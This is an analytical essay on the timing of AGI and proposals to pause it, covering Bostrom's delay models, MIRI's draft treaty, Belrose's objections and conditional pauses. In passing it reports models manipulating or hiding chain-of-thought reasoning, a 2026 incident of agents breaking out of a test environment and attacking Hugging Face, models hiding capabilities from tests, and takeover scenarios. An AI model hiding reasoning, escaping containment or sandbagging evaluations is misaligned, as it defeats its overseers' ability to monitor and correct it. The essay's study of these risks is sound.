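Pure time preference means caring less about an event simply because it happens later. It is separate from the chance of dying before the event, which Bostrom's death rates already cover. At a discount rate of 3%, the 1,400 years count as about 33 and the usual 40 as about 18, so an immediate launch beats no launch only if the risk is below 44%, rather than 97%.

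Discounting always favors a later launch if AGI makes life longer but no better. The main benefit of a launch is centuries of extra life, most of which an impatient person gives little weight, while the risk of dying at the launch falls on years that she values almost fully. With a 50% initial risk and safety progress of 1% a year, the best policy without discounting is to launch now. The best wait is three years at a discount rate of 1.5%, 29 years at 3%, and 56 years at 5%.

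If AGI also makes life better, discounting the future can favor a shorter delay instead. The next table shows Bostrom's results for the best delay when the initial risk is 50% and safety work reduces it by 10% a year.

| Discount rate | Life after AGI as good as now | Life after AGI twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 10.4 years | 7.7 years |
| 3% | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 5% | 12.5 years | 5.7 years |

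The delays get longer down the middle column and shorter down the last one, so knowing that Tom is more impatient than Vera is not enough to work out which of them would want AGI sooner.

Bostrom's formula shows how large the gap in quality has to be for the direction to change. With the discount rate written as ρ, the threshold for launching becomes

> (m₀ + ρ − (m₁ + ρ) × q₀/q₁)/(m₀ + ρ + r).

Raising ρ lowers this threshold, which means waiting longer, unless q₁/q₀ is greater than 1 + (m₀ − m₁)/r. If safety work reduces the risk by 10% a year, life after AGI needs to be only 23% better than life now for impatience to shorten the wait. If the reduction is only 1% a year, it has to be about 3.4 times as good. Many people who look forward to superintelligence expect an improvement of at least 23%, so impatience will usually make them want it sooner if safety work makes decent progress.

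As q₁ grows without limit, the risk threshold approaches (m₀ + ρ)/(m₀ + ρ + r), which is 34% for a 3% discount rate and a 10% yearly reduction in risk. If the risk is higher than that, it is better to wait however good life after AGI would be, because waiting improves the odds of reaching it.

### Caution, age and poverty

So far, the value of a person's remaining life has been proportional to its length, so 1,400 years count exactly 35 times as much as 40. Most people don't value their lives that way. Bostrom notes that few would accept a coin flip that doubled their remaining lifespan on heads and killed them on tails. He therefore adds utility curvature, using a value of 0.26 from studies of how people value length of life. (Jones's much higher values apply to yearly consumption.) At 0.26, a person would take the coin flip only if heads multiplied her remaining life by more than about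 2.6.

Curvature lengthens the best delay somewhat. If life after AGI is twice as good, the discount rate is 3%, and the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the delay rises from 6.7 years to 8.4. If the risk starts at 20%, the delay rises from zero to 1.1 years. Launching at the time Bostrom calculates to be best would still be very dangerous by most people's standards. In the 50% case, the launch would carry a 21% risk of killing everyone, even after more than eight years of safety work.

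The best launch date also differs from person to person. If the risk from a launch is 50% now and falls by 10% a year, and people care only about how long they live, someone with eight years left (a yearly death rate of about 12.5%) should want a launch immediately. Her grandson, who has 60 years left, should want to wait nearly 13 years. People with miserable lives also have less to lose and more to gain from a launch, so Bostrom expects the old, the sick and the poor to have an interest in an earlier date.

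Bostrom concludes that a policy giving extra weight to the worst-off should launch transformative AI sooner than one that treats everyone's interests equally. People in poor countries are younger on average, but he argues that this doesn't give them a reason to prefer waiting, because they still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

Some people think that a human life is complete after about 70 years and that further years add little. On this view, an early launch would be much less attractive, since the old would have little to gain and the young could lose most of a normal life. Bostrom thinks that people who hold this view confuse old age with the illness and loneliness that now come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

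Delaying AGI does less harm if people have other ways to live longer. Bostrom gives the example of people learning that medicine will cut age-related decline by 90% within five years. A 50-year delay would then carry the same risk of dying as a delay of less than 10 years does today. A commenter complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although he admits that it would change the answer considerably. Other commenters pointed to cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of later revival.

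Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine or cryonics would lengthen the best delay. But he said that longevity medicine has advanced slowly and that very few people sign up for cryonics. He also thought that AI short of superintelligence might speed up longevity research, which would be another reason to have any pause as late as possible.

### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Houlden's extension of Jones's model left open whether researchers can make AI safer while it is switched off. Bostrom's most detailed model deals with the related possibility that researchers will learn far more once they have the dangerous system to study. He divides the time before launch into two phases, the period until AGI exists and a deliberate pause between that point and large-scale deployment.

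During the first phase, researchers can study only weaker systems. Once AGI exists, they can test it directly and use it to speed up their work. Bostrom calls the resulting burst of progress a "safety windfall". In all eight of his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years of the pause and 25% a year for the next year. Progress then slows because researchers have solved the easier problems. The risk falls by only 5% or 10% a year for the next five years, depending on the scenario, and by 2% a year after that. The first 1.3 years of the pause remove almost half of the risk, while the next five years, at the 5% rate, remove less than a quarter of what is left.

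In one of Bostrom's scenarios, AGI is five years away and safety work reduces the risk by 5% a year until then. If deploying AGI today would carry a 20% risk, the best pause after it arrives is about nine months. If the risk would be 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years. When the planner can also choose when AGI arrives, the best plan in both cases is to build it immediately, pause for 1.3 years and then deploy it, 3.7 years before AGI would otherwise have existed. Bostrom calls this policy "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The planner builds AGI quickly because a year of safety work achieves less before AGI exists than during the pause.

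This looks like a compromise that gives Tom more of what he wants than Vera. Vera wants to delay AGI itself, whereas Bostrom's planner builds it sooner and then delays its use. The plan relies on an AGI that is safe enough to study before deployment. It also relies on the windfall, and Bostrom chose those percentages as illustrations rather than measuring them. If safety work in the first phase were as productive as work during the pause, the reason to prefer a late pause to an early one would disappear.

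The plan also needs someone who can stop for 1.3 years at the critical moment, but Bostrom says the leading developer is only "a small number of months" ahead. He admits that nobody controls the date of AGI and that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

In another version of the model, the planner doesn't know how risky the AGI is and learns from tests. A system with a 30% risk of catastrophe fails a given test 30% of the time, so one pass proves little, but repeated failures are a strong warning. The planner launches early if the results are good and late if they are bad, rather than on a date fixed in advance. In the scenario with AGI five years away, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In a scenario where AGI already exists, testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 years to 4.2 and slightly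 raises the risk. A promise to act on the evidence is therefore better than a promise to pause for a fixed time, provided that developers keep their word when the results are bad.

### Consent, preferences and future generations

Bostrom writes in the paper that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and he leaves the impersonal view for future work. On LessWrong, he said he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is correct, or that he would endorse it "all-things-considered". He thinks its implications are worth working out because it may be one part of a more plausible view.

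The mathematician Olle Häggström calls this a "deniability clause" in *Full speed ahead!*. He is angry with Bostrom, whom he counts among the thinkers who have most influenced his views on AI. He expects people to use the paper to argue for racing ahead, while Bostrom can say that he was only working out what one moral view implies. Häggström insists that Bostrom is responsible for what he publishes now and what he postpones, since a misaligned superintelligence might arrive before the impersonal analysis does. When a LessWrong commenter made a similar prediction, Bostrom agreed that it was plausible and said he had no particular talent for staying "on message".

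Häggström's most practical objection is about consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes the most momentous step in human history. He doesn't ask for unanimity, which would amount to a ban. Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent, and Häggström finds this "shockingly elitist".

A commenter had made a related complaint that the surgery analogy seems to have a social planner decide on the patient's behalf. Bostrom replied that a patient normally makes the final decision, but an analysis of the risks can still help her make it. He said such an analysis can also help with decisions about AI, whoever ought to make them. He also expects the process that settles the matter not to be especially legitimate, so he is more interested in how people can nudge it in a better direction.

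That answer is fair about the calculation, since Vera and Tom would still have to decide how to vote in a world referendum. But requiring consent can change policy even when nobody's forecast or values change. If Tom accepts Häggström's condition, he has to oppose a launch until a majority supports it, however many years of life he expects the launch to add.

Häggström also doubts that Bostrom's calculation captures what people want. He thinks ordinary people would refuse even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000, and would find the question absurd. He considers it paternalistic to tell them that they misunderstand their own interests, and he won't accept such paternalism when it could mean a 95% chance of killing everyone. Neither he nor Bostrom offers survey evidence on how much risk people would accept for a longer life.

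Bostrom considers people's concern for others, but mainly for others already alive. He thinks these concerns may roughly cancel out, since a grandmother might want to delay AI for her grandson's sake while he might want to hurry it for hers. Häggström points out that this leaves out people who, like him, care about future generations. When commenters raised the wish that the world not end, Bostrom said it belonged in the impersonal analysis he had set aside.

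The disagreement then turned to how much people care about the distant future. Bostrom argued that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might live thousands of years from now. His critic cited climate policy and nuclear waste storage, both of which involve planning many decades ahead, and said that caring less about future people is very different from not caring about extinction. Another commenter cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way.

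One commenter's calculation suggests that the question of whose lives count doesn't need a precise answer. The commenter reran Bostrom's undiscounted model for people who would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, purely self-interested people would launch after eight months and have a life expectancy of 1,120 years. Those willing to make the sacrifice would accept 1,008 years and wait 11 years to launch, which would reduce the risk at launch from about 19% to 6%. In every case that Bostrom's table covers, the sacrifice delayed the launch by at least four years.

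This is a strong objection to treating the 2026 results as policy advice. Someone can care about herself nine times as much as about everyone who will live after her combined and still want a long delay. But the delay achieves nothing if safety research makes no progress during it.

### Commenters who want more speed than Bostrom

Some readers thought Bostrom had been too cautious. One wrote that they would "go even further" and that policy should usually benefit the billions of people who are alive now or soon will be. They said that pausing AI would gravely harm those people by delaying medical progress, and that the LessWrong community avoids taking this harm seriously because it is uncomfortable. They also rejected the impersonal view outright, calling it a "ghastly" moral stance because, if 10²³ potential people each have significant moral weight, everyone alive today counts for almost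 nothing.

Another participant objected to the word "harm", saying that when a cure arrives late, people miss out on a benefit. A patient can sue the factory whose pollution gave him cancer, but not a scientist who retired a year before finding the cure. The first commenter answered that someone who holds a gun to a surgeon's head does harm the patient, and that a government does something similar when it forcibly stops companies from developing medicines.

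Their dispute matters because many people think causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. On that view, if a pause only fails to save people while a launch that goes wrong kills them, deaths from delay should count for less in the delay test than deaths from AI. If enforcing a pause itself kills people, both kinds of death should count equally, as they do in Bostrom's models.

A second enthusiast argued that AGI is humanity's best way out of a period in which nuclear war and other dangers threaten its survival, and that people who want a ban should propose another way out. This argument also works on the impersonal view, but it depends on how likely those dangers are to end humanity. One respondent estimated the risk of nuclear war and similar disasters at perhaps 1% a year and thought humanity would probably recover from most of them. If so, even a large risk of such disasters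 is a weak reason to accept a 10% chance of extinction now.

The first commenter conceded that their case for acceleration "depends in large part on the risk being low". They would not give potential people so much weight whatever the risk, but much of their disagreement with Häggström comes from a different forecast.

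## The proposed global ban and the argument that a pause would backfire

Bostrom assumes in his models that safety researchers reduce the risk from AI by a fixed percentage each year. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that today's researchers can solve the problem, and they want a decades-long global ban. In *AI pause will likely backfire*, the AI researcher Nora Belrose (2023) argued that a pause would make a catastrophe more likely. These writers disagree about what delay would achieve, and they would still disagree if they all used the same discount rate.

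### From training to extinction

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Soares is its president. Their argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) starts from how companies make AI. A programmer chooses every instruction in ordinary software and can look for the faulty line when something goes wrong. A language model's responses instead depend on numbers called weights, which an automatic procedure adjusts repeatedly during training so that the responses score better. The finished model may have trillions of weights, and as Scher and colleagues point out, nobody can edit them by hand to give the model a particular goal.

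Training rewards behavior, and different motives can produce the same behavior. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI developers to natural selection. Selection favored people who ate nourishing food, but it made them like certain tastes instead of giving them a concept of healthy eating, so many of their descendants love junk food. An AI that acts helpfully during training might likewise want something that only coincided with helpfulness during training.

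Unintended motives become more dangerous as AI becomes more capable. MIRI argues that solving problems over a long period is essentially the same as pursuing a goal, so a useful superintelligence would almost certainly have goals. A superintelligence whose goals left no place for people might kill them to stop them from building a rival, or as a side effect of some other project.

Engineers normally fix their mistakes after something fails. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI developers can test their methods only on AIs too weak to overpower humanity, and that the methods must then work the first time on one that could. Scher and colleagues doubt that developers can hand the safety research to AI, because an AI capable of finding the solution may already be dangerous.

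The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies* quotes the book's conclusion that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques". MIRI's research leaders put the probability of extinction above 90% unless governments intervene aggressively and soon.

Few people in the field dispute the starting point, that modern AI is "grown more than designed", as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, puts it, according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. The later steps are more doubtful. People's taste for junk food shows that natural selection can miss its target, but most people still eat well enough to live, so it didn't miss by much. A review in Lawfare lists three questions the book leaves open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what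 will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

Belrose draws a different lesson from biology. Evolution can't directly change a living animal's brain, but the brain's reward system can, and it reliably gives people empathy and parental instincts. Belrose thinks developers are in the position of the reward system and can also read and change every weight. If an AI were secretly planning murder, training would tend to remove the plan because it doesn't improve the AI's score.

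One commenter on the essay was unconvinced, arguing that planning and gathering knowledge do improve scores, and that an AI that became good at both might later see killing people as useful. The commenter also doubted that researchers could tell whether a model that behaves well in training would behave well everywhere.

### What the treaty would prohibit

Scher and colleagues belong to MIRI's technical governance team, and their draft treaty closely resembles *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* on the book's website. Both would prohibit any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times that many, so even a run of that size would be banned. Developers would have to report runs above 10²² operations and let inspectors monitor them, while smaller runs would need no approval.

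People could keep using existing models. The website's draft would limit further training of those models to 10²³ operations. The treaty's executive council could allow exceptions for safety tests, self-driving cars or medicine by a two-thirds vote.

Governments would enforce these limits by controlling chips. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a declared facility open to inspectors. The website's draft gives countries 120 days to find and move all these chips. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so someone who stayed just under the chip limit could break the reporting rule fairly easily but would struggle to train a prohibited model.

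Governments would look for hidden chips by combining sales records, power consumption data, surprise inspections and tips from whistleblowers. At first, inspectors would need constant physical access to the declared chips, because nobody has yet developed reliable devices for monitoring them remotely.

The treaty would also ban research into more efficient training. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train now would take about 4 × 10²¹ in five years, which is below the reporting threshold. Eventually people could train dangerous models on home computers. They say they are "not excited" about restricting research, but they see no other way to make the limits last. They think governments could check compliance through interviews and intelligence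 work, because few people, perhaps tens of thousands, have the relevant skills.

Countries that broke the rules or refused to join would face sanctions first and then attempts to disrupt their projects. Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike, and Belrose quotes this line as evidence that a pause could lead to war. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither the United States nor China is currently worried enough to sign.

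Belrose would oppose even a pause that every country joined, because the global authority needed to enforce it might become a permanent tyranny. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse the treaty's powers, but they expect worse without it, since the people controlling an aligned superintelligence, perhaps only one to ten of them, could gain unrivaled power. Neither side estimates the probabilities of these outcomes, which could decide the matter. If a treaty lowered the risk of extinction by one percentage point and raised the risk of permanent tyranny by one point, someone who considered the two equally bad would see no net benefit.

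### Smarter humans first

Yudkowsky and Soares don't want the ban to be permanent. In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, they answer that it can't, because researchers would eventually find ways around it, and that it shouldn't, because humanity's descendants deserve to explore the stars and "become whatever they wish to be". They appear to favor building superintelligence eventually. They propose using the time the ban provides to make people much more intelligent through biotechnology, until some researchers are so good that whenever they expect a project to finish on time, it does. Those researchers might then align a superintelligence on the first try.

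The genetically enhanced children in this plan would need 20 years or more to grow up and train as researchers, so the first decade of a ban might lower the risk very little. As in some of Houlden's corrected results, a delay might be worthwhile only if it is long.

Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could lift the restrictions, without waiting for smarter humans, once alignment researchers have a years-long record of success and agree on methods that work for superintelligence. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and a cautious project under global monitoring. Scher and colleagues say a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, and they would rather prepare for a long halt and end it early.

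### The Statement on Superintelligence

A much shorter proposal has attracted far more support. The Future of Life Institute launched its *Statement on Superintelligence* on October 22, 2025, and Bloomberg covered it the same day in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development "will be done safely and controllably", and "strong public buy-in".

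The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They also include people who rarely sign the same document, such as the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Prince Harry and Meghan. The total is uncertain because the statement's site shows 71,390 signatures, while the Future of Life Institute lists 134,015 elsewhere.

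The coalition can be this broad partly because the statement gives no dates, computing limits or method of enforcement. Someone who thinks scientists will need two years to learn how to control superintelligence can sign alongside someone who thinks they will need fifty. Russell says the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The condition about public support resembles Häggström's demand for majority consent.

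In a poll the Future of Life Institute released with the statement, 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the current lack of regulation. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, summarized this as 95% of Americans not wanting "a race to superintelligence". That overstates the result, since a person can want regulation and still want the United States to develop superintelligence first.

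### How a pause could make AI more dangerous

The 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause drew criticism both for asking too little and for proposing a pause at all. Yudkowsky replied in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* that governments should shut down every large cluster of AI chips and limit the computing power used in training, lowering the limit as algorithms improve. Belrose's essay, written later that year for a debate on pausing, gave three reasons to expect a pause to do harm.

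The first is compute overhang, a surplus of computing power that builds up while developers aren't allowed to use it for training. Belrose noted that most pause proposals left chipmakers free to improve their products. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years, as it did from 2006 to 2021, it grows 16-fold during a ten-year pause and 256-fold in twenty years. When the pause ends, developers can use all of this improvement at once, so AI improves in one large jump instead of small steps.

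Belrose attributed almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment to sudden jumps in AI capability. When progress is gradual, researchers can use a well-tested AI to help align one that is only slightly more capable, and they have time to correct mistakes. Ending the pause gradually would only partly solve the problem. If governments released the 16-fold improvement over two years, available computing power would double every six months, five times as fast as it would have without a pause.

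Algorithms could create a much larger overhang than chips. At the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, a 16-fold gain from better algorithms would take only about two and a half years, and ten years would bring a gain of nearly 60,000-fold. A pause that stopped large training runs but let researchers keep improving algorithms would therefore end in an enormous jump. The research ban in MIRI's treaty would prevent most of this overhang.

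The treaty would still leave large stocks of chips in monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues admit that a country could abandon the agreement and use them before anyone could stop it. If governments instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues chose the riskier option of keeping the chips so that people could go on using today's AI.

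Belrose's second reason was that alignment researchers need capable systems to study. A pause in 2023 would have limited them to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, which Belrose thought developers could already align fairly well. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to experiment on. They spent much of their time on theory, and in Belrose's view they achieved very little.

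Belrose also expected a pause to move AI work to less careful developers. Some companies would secretly train models on computers in countries that hadn't paused. The researchers least worried about safety would join foreign laboratories, perhaps without leaving home, and governments outside the agreement would invest more to overtake the countries inside it. This shift is the last term of the delay test, and a treaty that worked everywhere would nearly eliminate it.

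### What has happened since 2023

Researchers have since had three years to study more capable models, and some of what they learned would have been hard to learn from GPT-4. Companies look for misbehavior by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working on a task. Pachocki reports that advanced models such as GPT-6 Astra can now manipulate that reasoning, and that some can complete multi-step tasks without writing out their reasoning at all. Belrose was right that work on real systems would be informative, and Amodei's view that extra time is useful now but wasn't in 2023 fits that claim.

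Belrose's confidence that alignment was going well has held up less well. In the July 2026 incident, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Pachocki wrote that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed "for much longer". Access to better models has helped researchers find problems faster than they can fix them.

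Belrose also expected progress to stay gradual unless a pause interrupted it, because each increase in computing power brings a smaller improvement. But AI now does some of the research that produces better AI. Kahn reports that by mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 workdays of AI agent effort for each human workday. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If this research leads to a sudden jump even without a pause, the risk of a jump is a weaker argument against pausing. But chips that accumulated during a pause could run many more automated researchers when it ended, which would make an overhang more dangerous than Belrose supposed.

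OpenAI's argument in 2023 supported hurrying as well as not pausing. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, the company wrote that a gradual transition to AGI is better than a sudden one and that its best safety work had come from its most capable models. The LessWrong post *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond* quotes a further passage saying that many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds". Takeoff is the period between the first AGI and much more powerful successors. The company reasoned that if AGI arrived while computing power was still scarce, takeoff would probably be slower and researchers would have more time to solve safety problems.

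A commenter on the post pointed out that Altman was later raising money to manufacture more AI chips, which someone who fears a surplus of computing power has good reason not to do. The commenter suspected that OpenAI had found a justification for what it already wanted to do. Another commenter thought the release of ChatGPT had sped up the race between companies and made coordination harder.

By September 2026, Pachocki was giving a different reason for speed. He wrote that the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models was "the need to build defensive systems". Scher and colleagues doubt that defense can keep up, because attackers may get the new capabilities before defenders have used them to fix every weakness. In the same essay, Pachocki hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies share safety standards. OpenAI paused some training after the Hugging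 Face attack and says it doesn't yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. The company had already written in 2023 that developers would probably need to slow down "at critical junctures".

### Pausing when tests show danger

A conditional pause would begin only when tests find a specified dangerous capability. Until then, people would keep benefiting from better AI, and researchers would have newer models to study. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a voluntary framework that links measured capabilities to safeguards. Pachocki wants these frameworks to become mandatory, with outside auditors and governments enforcing them.

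OpenAI's recent experience is not very reassuring. GPT-6 Astra is the first model the company has rated a "critical" cybersecurity risk under its own framework. OpenAI tightened its internal security in response to early evidence of the model's abilities, then began releasing the model. It did pause some training that summer, but only after its agents had attacked another company.

Yudkowsky and Soares reject waiting for such evidence because nobody knows which capabilities will be critical or how close today's AIs are to them. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, they note that human brains are anatomically similar to those of our close relatives but three or four times larger. Our ancestors' brains grew gradually, but the result was still an enormous gap in ability. A model that passed every test could therefore be one ordinary upgrade away from being dangerous.

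Scher and colleagues add that a late pause is harder to enforce. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments have to control everyone who might run a copy of it, as well as everyone who might train another. By then there will also be more chips to track, and perhaps secret government facilities to find.

How much these objections matter depends on how good the tests are. Suppose 10% of possible AGI systems would cause a catastrophe, and a year of safety work would fix one in ten of those. Always pausing for a year would then lower the risk from 10% to 9%, which on average saves 80 million lives and loses 62 million. Now suppose developers pause only after a warning, and the tests flag 80% of dangerous systems and 20% of safe ones. Developers pause in 26% of cases, so the average number of lives lost falls to 16 million, while the number saved falls only to 64 million. The net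 gain rises from 18 million lives to 48 million.

If dangerous models learn to hide what they can do and the tests catch only 20% of them, the net gain drops to less than 4 million. If the warning comes too late for anyone to stop the system, the pause saves no one. Uncertainty about the thresholds is therefore a reason to set the trigger low, and MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations is in effect a trigger that developers have already passed.

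### How much a year of delay has to achieve

None of these authors estimates how much one year of delay would change the risk. The figures below illustrate their positions. They count only people now alive, leave out rivals, and assume, as before, that advanced AI would prevent all 62 million deaths a year.

| Policy | Effect on catastrophe probability | Lives saved | Deaths during the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
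| 20-year ban, high initial risk | 90% to 9% | 6.5 billion | 1.24 billion |
| 20-year ban, lower initial risk | 10% to 1% | 720 million | 1.24 billion |
| Five-year pause | 10% to 6% | 320 million | 310 million |
| One-year pause followed by a jump | 10% to 10.5% | −40 million | 62 million |

The ban removes nine-tenths of the risk whether the initial risk is 90% or 10%, but it is worthwhile only in the first case, where it lowers the risk by about four percentage points for each year of delay. When the initial risk is 10%, the reduction is under half a point a year, less than the minimum of 0.78 that would justify the delay.

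Scher and colleagues consider a 10% risk reason enough for a long halt. Completely removing a 10% risk of everyone dying would save an expected 800 million lives, but if AI would otherwise prevent all ordinary deaths, a halt would lose that many in about 13 years. To defend a longer halt, they would have to expect AI to prevent fewer deaths, give extra weight to the worst case, or count future generations. On the impersonal view, which counts future generations, cutting the risk by nine percentage points easily justifies a 20-year delay.

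The same change of moral view strengthens Belrose's objection. In the last row of the table, a year of safety research lowers the risk by half a point, but the jump afterward raises it by a full point, so the pause does more harm the more future people are at stake. Even if Yudkowsky and Belrose agreed that preventing extinction matters more than anything else, Yudkowsky would still demand a ban and Belrose would still oppose even a pause.

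## Whether one actor's restraint changes the outcome

A global treaty would bind everyone, but companies and engineers can decide only for themselves. An engineer who agrees with Vera that AGI should come later might still doubt that refusing to build it herself would delay it at all. Her decision depends on its counterfactual impact, the difference it makes compared with what would have happened otherwise.

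In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that one actor's restraint makes little difference to the outcome. In their view, inventors develop each technology soon after its prerequisites exist, so restraint mostly changes who builds it. They compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, and say barriers can slow the stream but never stop it. The three founded Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all human work.

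Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that societies really do choose which technologies to pursue, and often decline or delay valuable ones. She tentatively favors slowing AI down, but mainly asks people who fear AI to stop dismissing the idea without thinking about it.

### Similar dates, different views of delay

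In April 2025, Erdil told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel that by around 2045 AI would be able to do every job a person can do remotely. Besiroglu expected this about five years sooner. In a podcast with Erdil published the month before, Barnett gave a median of 10 to 15 years for AI capable enough to make the economy grow by 30% a year. Grace, in the interview behind *AI Probability Trees*, gave even odds that by 2040 AI tools could run a civil service department with a hundredth of the staff.

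The milestones differ, but all four dates fall between 2035 and 2045. The dates are also rough. Erdil gave about 30 years for full automation of remote work in the March podcast but about 20 in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), a larger gap than the one between him and Grace. All four expected AGI later than Amodei does, though some may have changed their minds since. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* tracks prominent forecasters, and everyone in it who revised a date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

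The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *You Better Mechanize* that founding the company makes sense given its founders' beliefs, especially that AGI is relatively far off, though he thinks those beliefs are wrong. But Grace's forecast date is about as distant as theirs and she gives the opposite advice, so the date can't be the whole explanation.

They disagree more about what delay would achieve. If AI of the kind Grace describes arrives by 2040, she sees a 70% chance that AI agents come to control most resources, a 90% chance that those agents achieve their goals, and a 50% chance that the goals are bad. Multiplying these gives a 31.5% chance of disaster if the AI arrives, or about 15% overall. She also thinks a ten-year delay would reduce the badness by 30%. That takes about 9.5 percentage points off the 31.5%, which is worth 756 million lives in the delay test. Ten years of ordinary deaths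 come to 620 million, so on Grace's numbers the delay is narrowly worthwhile.

Erdil told Patel it wasn't obvious that going faster or slower makes a disaster more or less likely. He argued, much as Belrose did, that alignment researchers limited to the computing budgets of 2016 would have made no progress. If delay achieves nothing, any delay fails the test. Erdil also said each year's delay would mean 100 million deaths or more, though the actual figure is about 62 million. His figure would be enough to rule out even Grace's ten-year delay.

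### Simultaneous invention

The best evidence for technological determinism, the view that technology follows a course nobody can choose, comes from inventors who had the same idea at about the same time. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the modern way of smelting aluminum in 1886. Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle ran their first jet engines a month apart in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. Barnett and colleagues quote the sociologist Robert Merton, who thought multiple independent discoveries were the normal pattern in science and single discoveries needed special explanation.

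These cases show that an invention rarely depends on one inventor. If Hall had given up, Héroult would still have found the aluminum process that year. The cases are much weaker evidence about what happens when many people hold back together, because nobody was trying to stop either man. The aluminum story is therefore relevant to an engineer deciding whether to resign, but of little use to a government deciding whether to sign a treaty.

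Even when nobody is holding back, years can pass between a technology becoming possible and someone building it. The biologist Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mold killed bacteria, but according to Grace, nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. Bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year at the time. Barnett and colleagues give GPT-4 as an example of a shorter delay, since enough computing power to train it became available around 2020 and OpenAI trained it in 2022. That delay of about two years is short by historical standards, but it is as long as many of the pauses people now debate.

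Barnett and colleagues also point out that isolated civilizations arrived at many of the same inventions, including the wheel. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, replies that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys and never used them for transport. Drago argues that a shortage of draft animals doesn't explain this, because people could have pushed carts themselves. The example shows that a society can understand a useful technology and still not use it. It is weak evidence about AI, though, because the Aztecs had no neighbors with carts to compete against.

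### Technologies that people held back

Grace lists technologies that seem valuable but that people have developed or adopted far more slowly than they could have because of worries about safety or ethics. They include nuclear energy, geoengineering, human cloning and a vaccine against strep A bacteria. US regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while strep A killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries with very different cultures often showed similar caution without any treaty. For example, China imprisoned a scientist who had edited the genes of embryos that became babies.

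Barnett and colleagues answer that nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal and gas do the same job at a similar price. They say cloning would take decades or centuries to give a country an advantage and has been feasible for only about a generation. They think a fairer test is a technology that quickly provides a unique benefit. Many countries built nuclear weapons despite efforts to limit them. When the US government tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s, its policy collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet.

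Drago objects that this makes the theory impossible to refute, since its defenders can always say that a technology people declined didn't have decisive advantages. The objection is fair unless someone specifies beforehand how large an advantage has to be and how quickly it has to arrive. AI would presumably meet any such threshold, so the useful comparison is with cases that share its main features.

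| Technology | Profit | Military value | Ease of concealment | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Small and slow | Slight | Fairly easy at first | Hardly anyone pursues it |
| Nuclear power | Large, but other fuels compete | Mostly indirect | Hard | Much slower growth than possible |
| Nuclear weapons | None | Enormous | Hard, especially tests | Nine countries have them |
| Strong encryption | Large | Large | Very easy | Restrictions collapsed |
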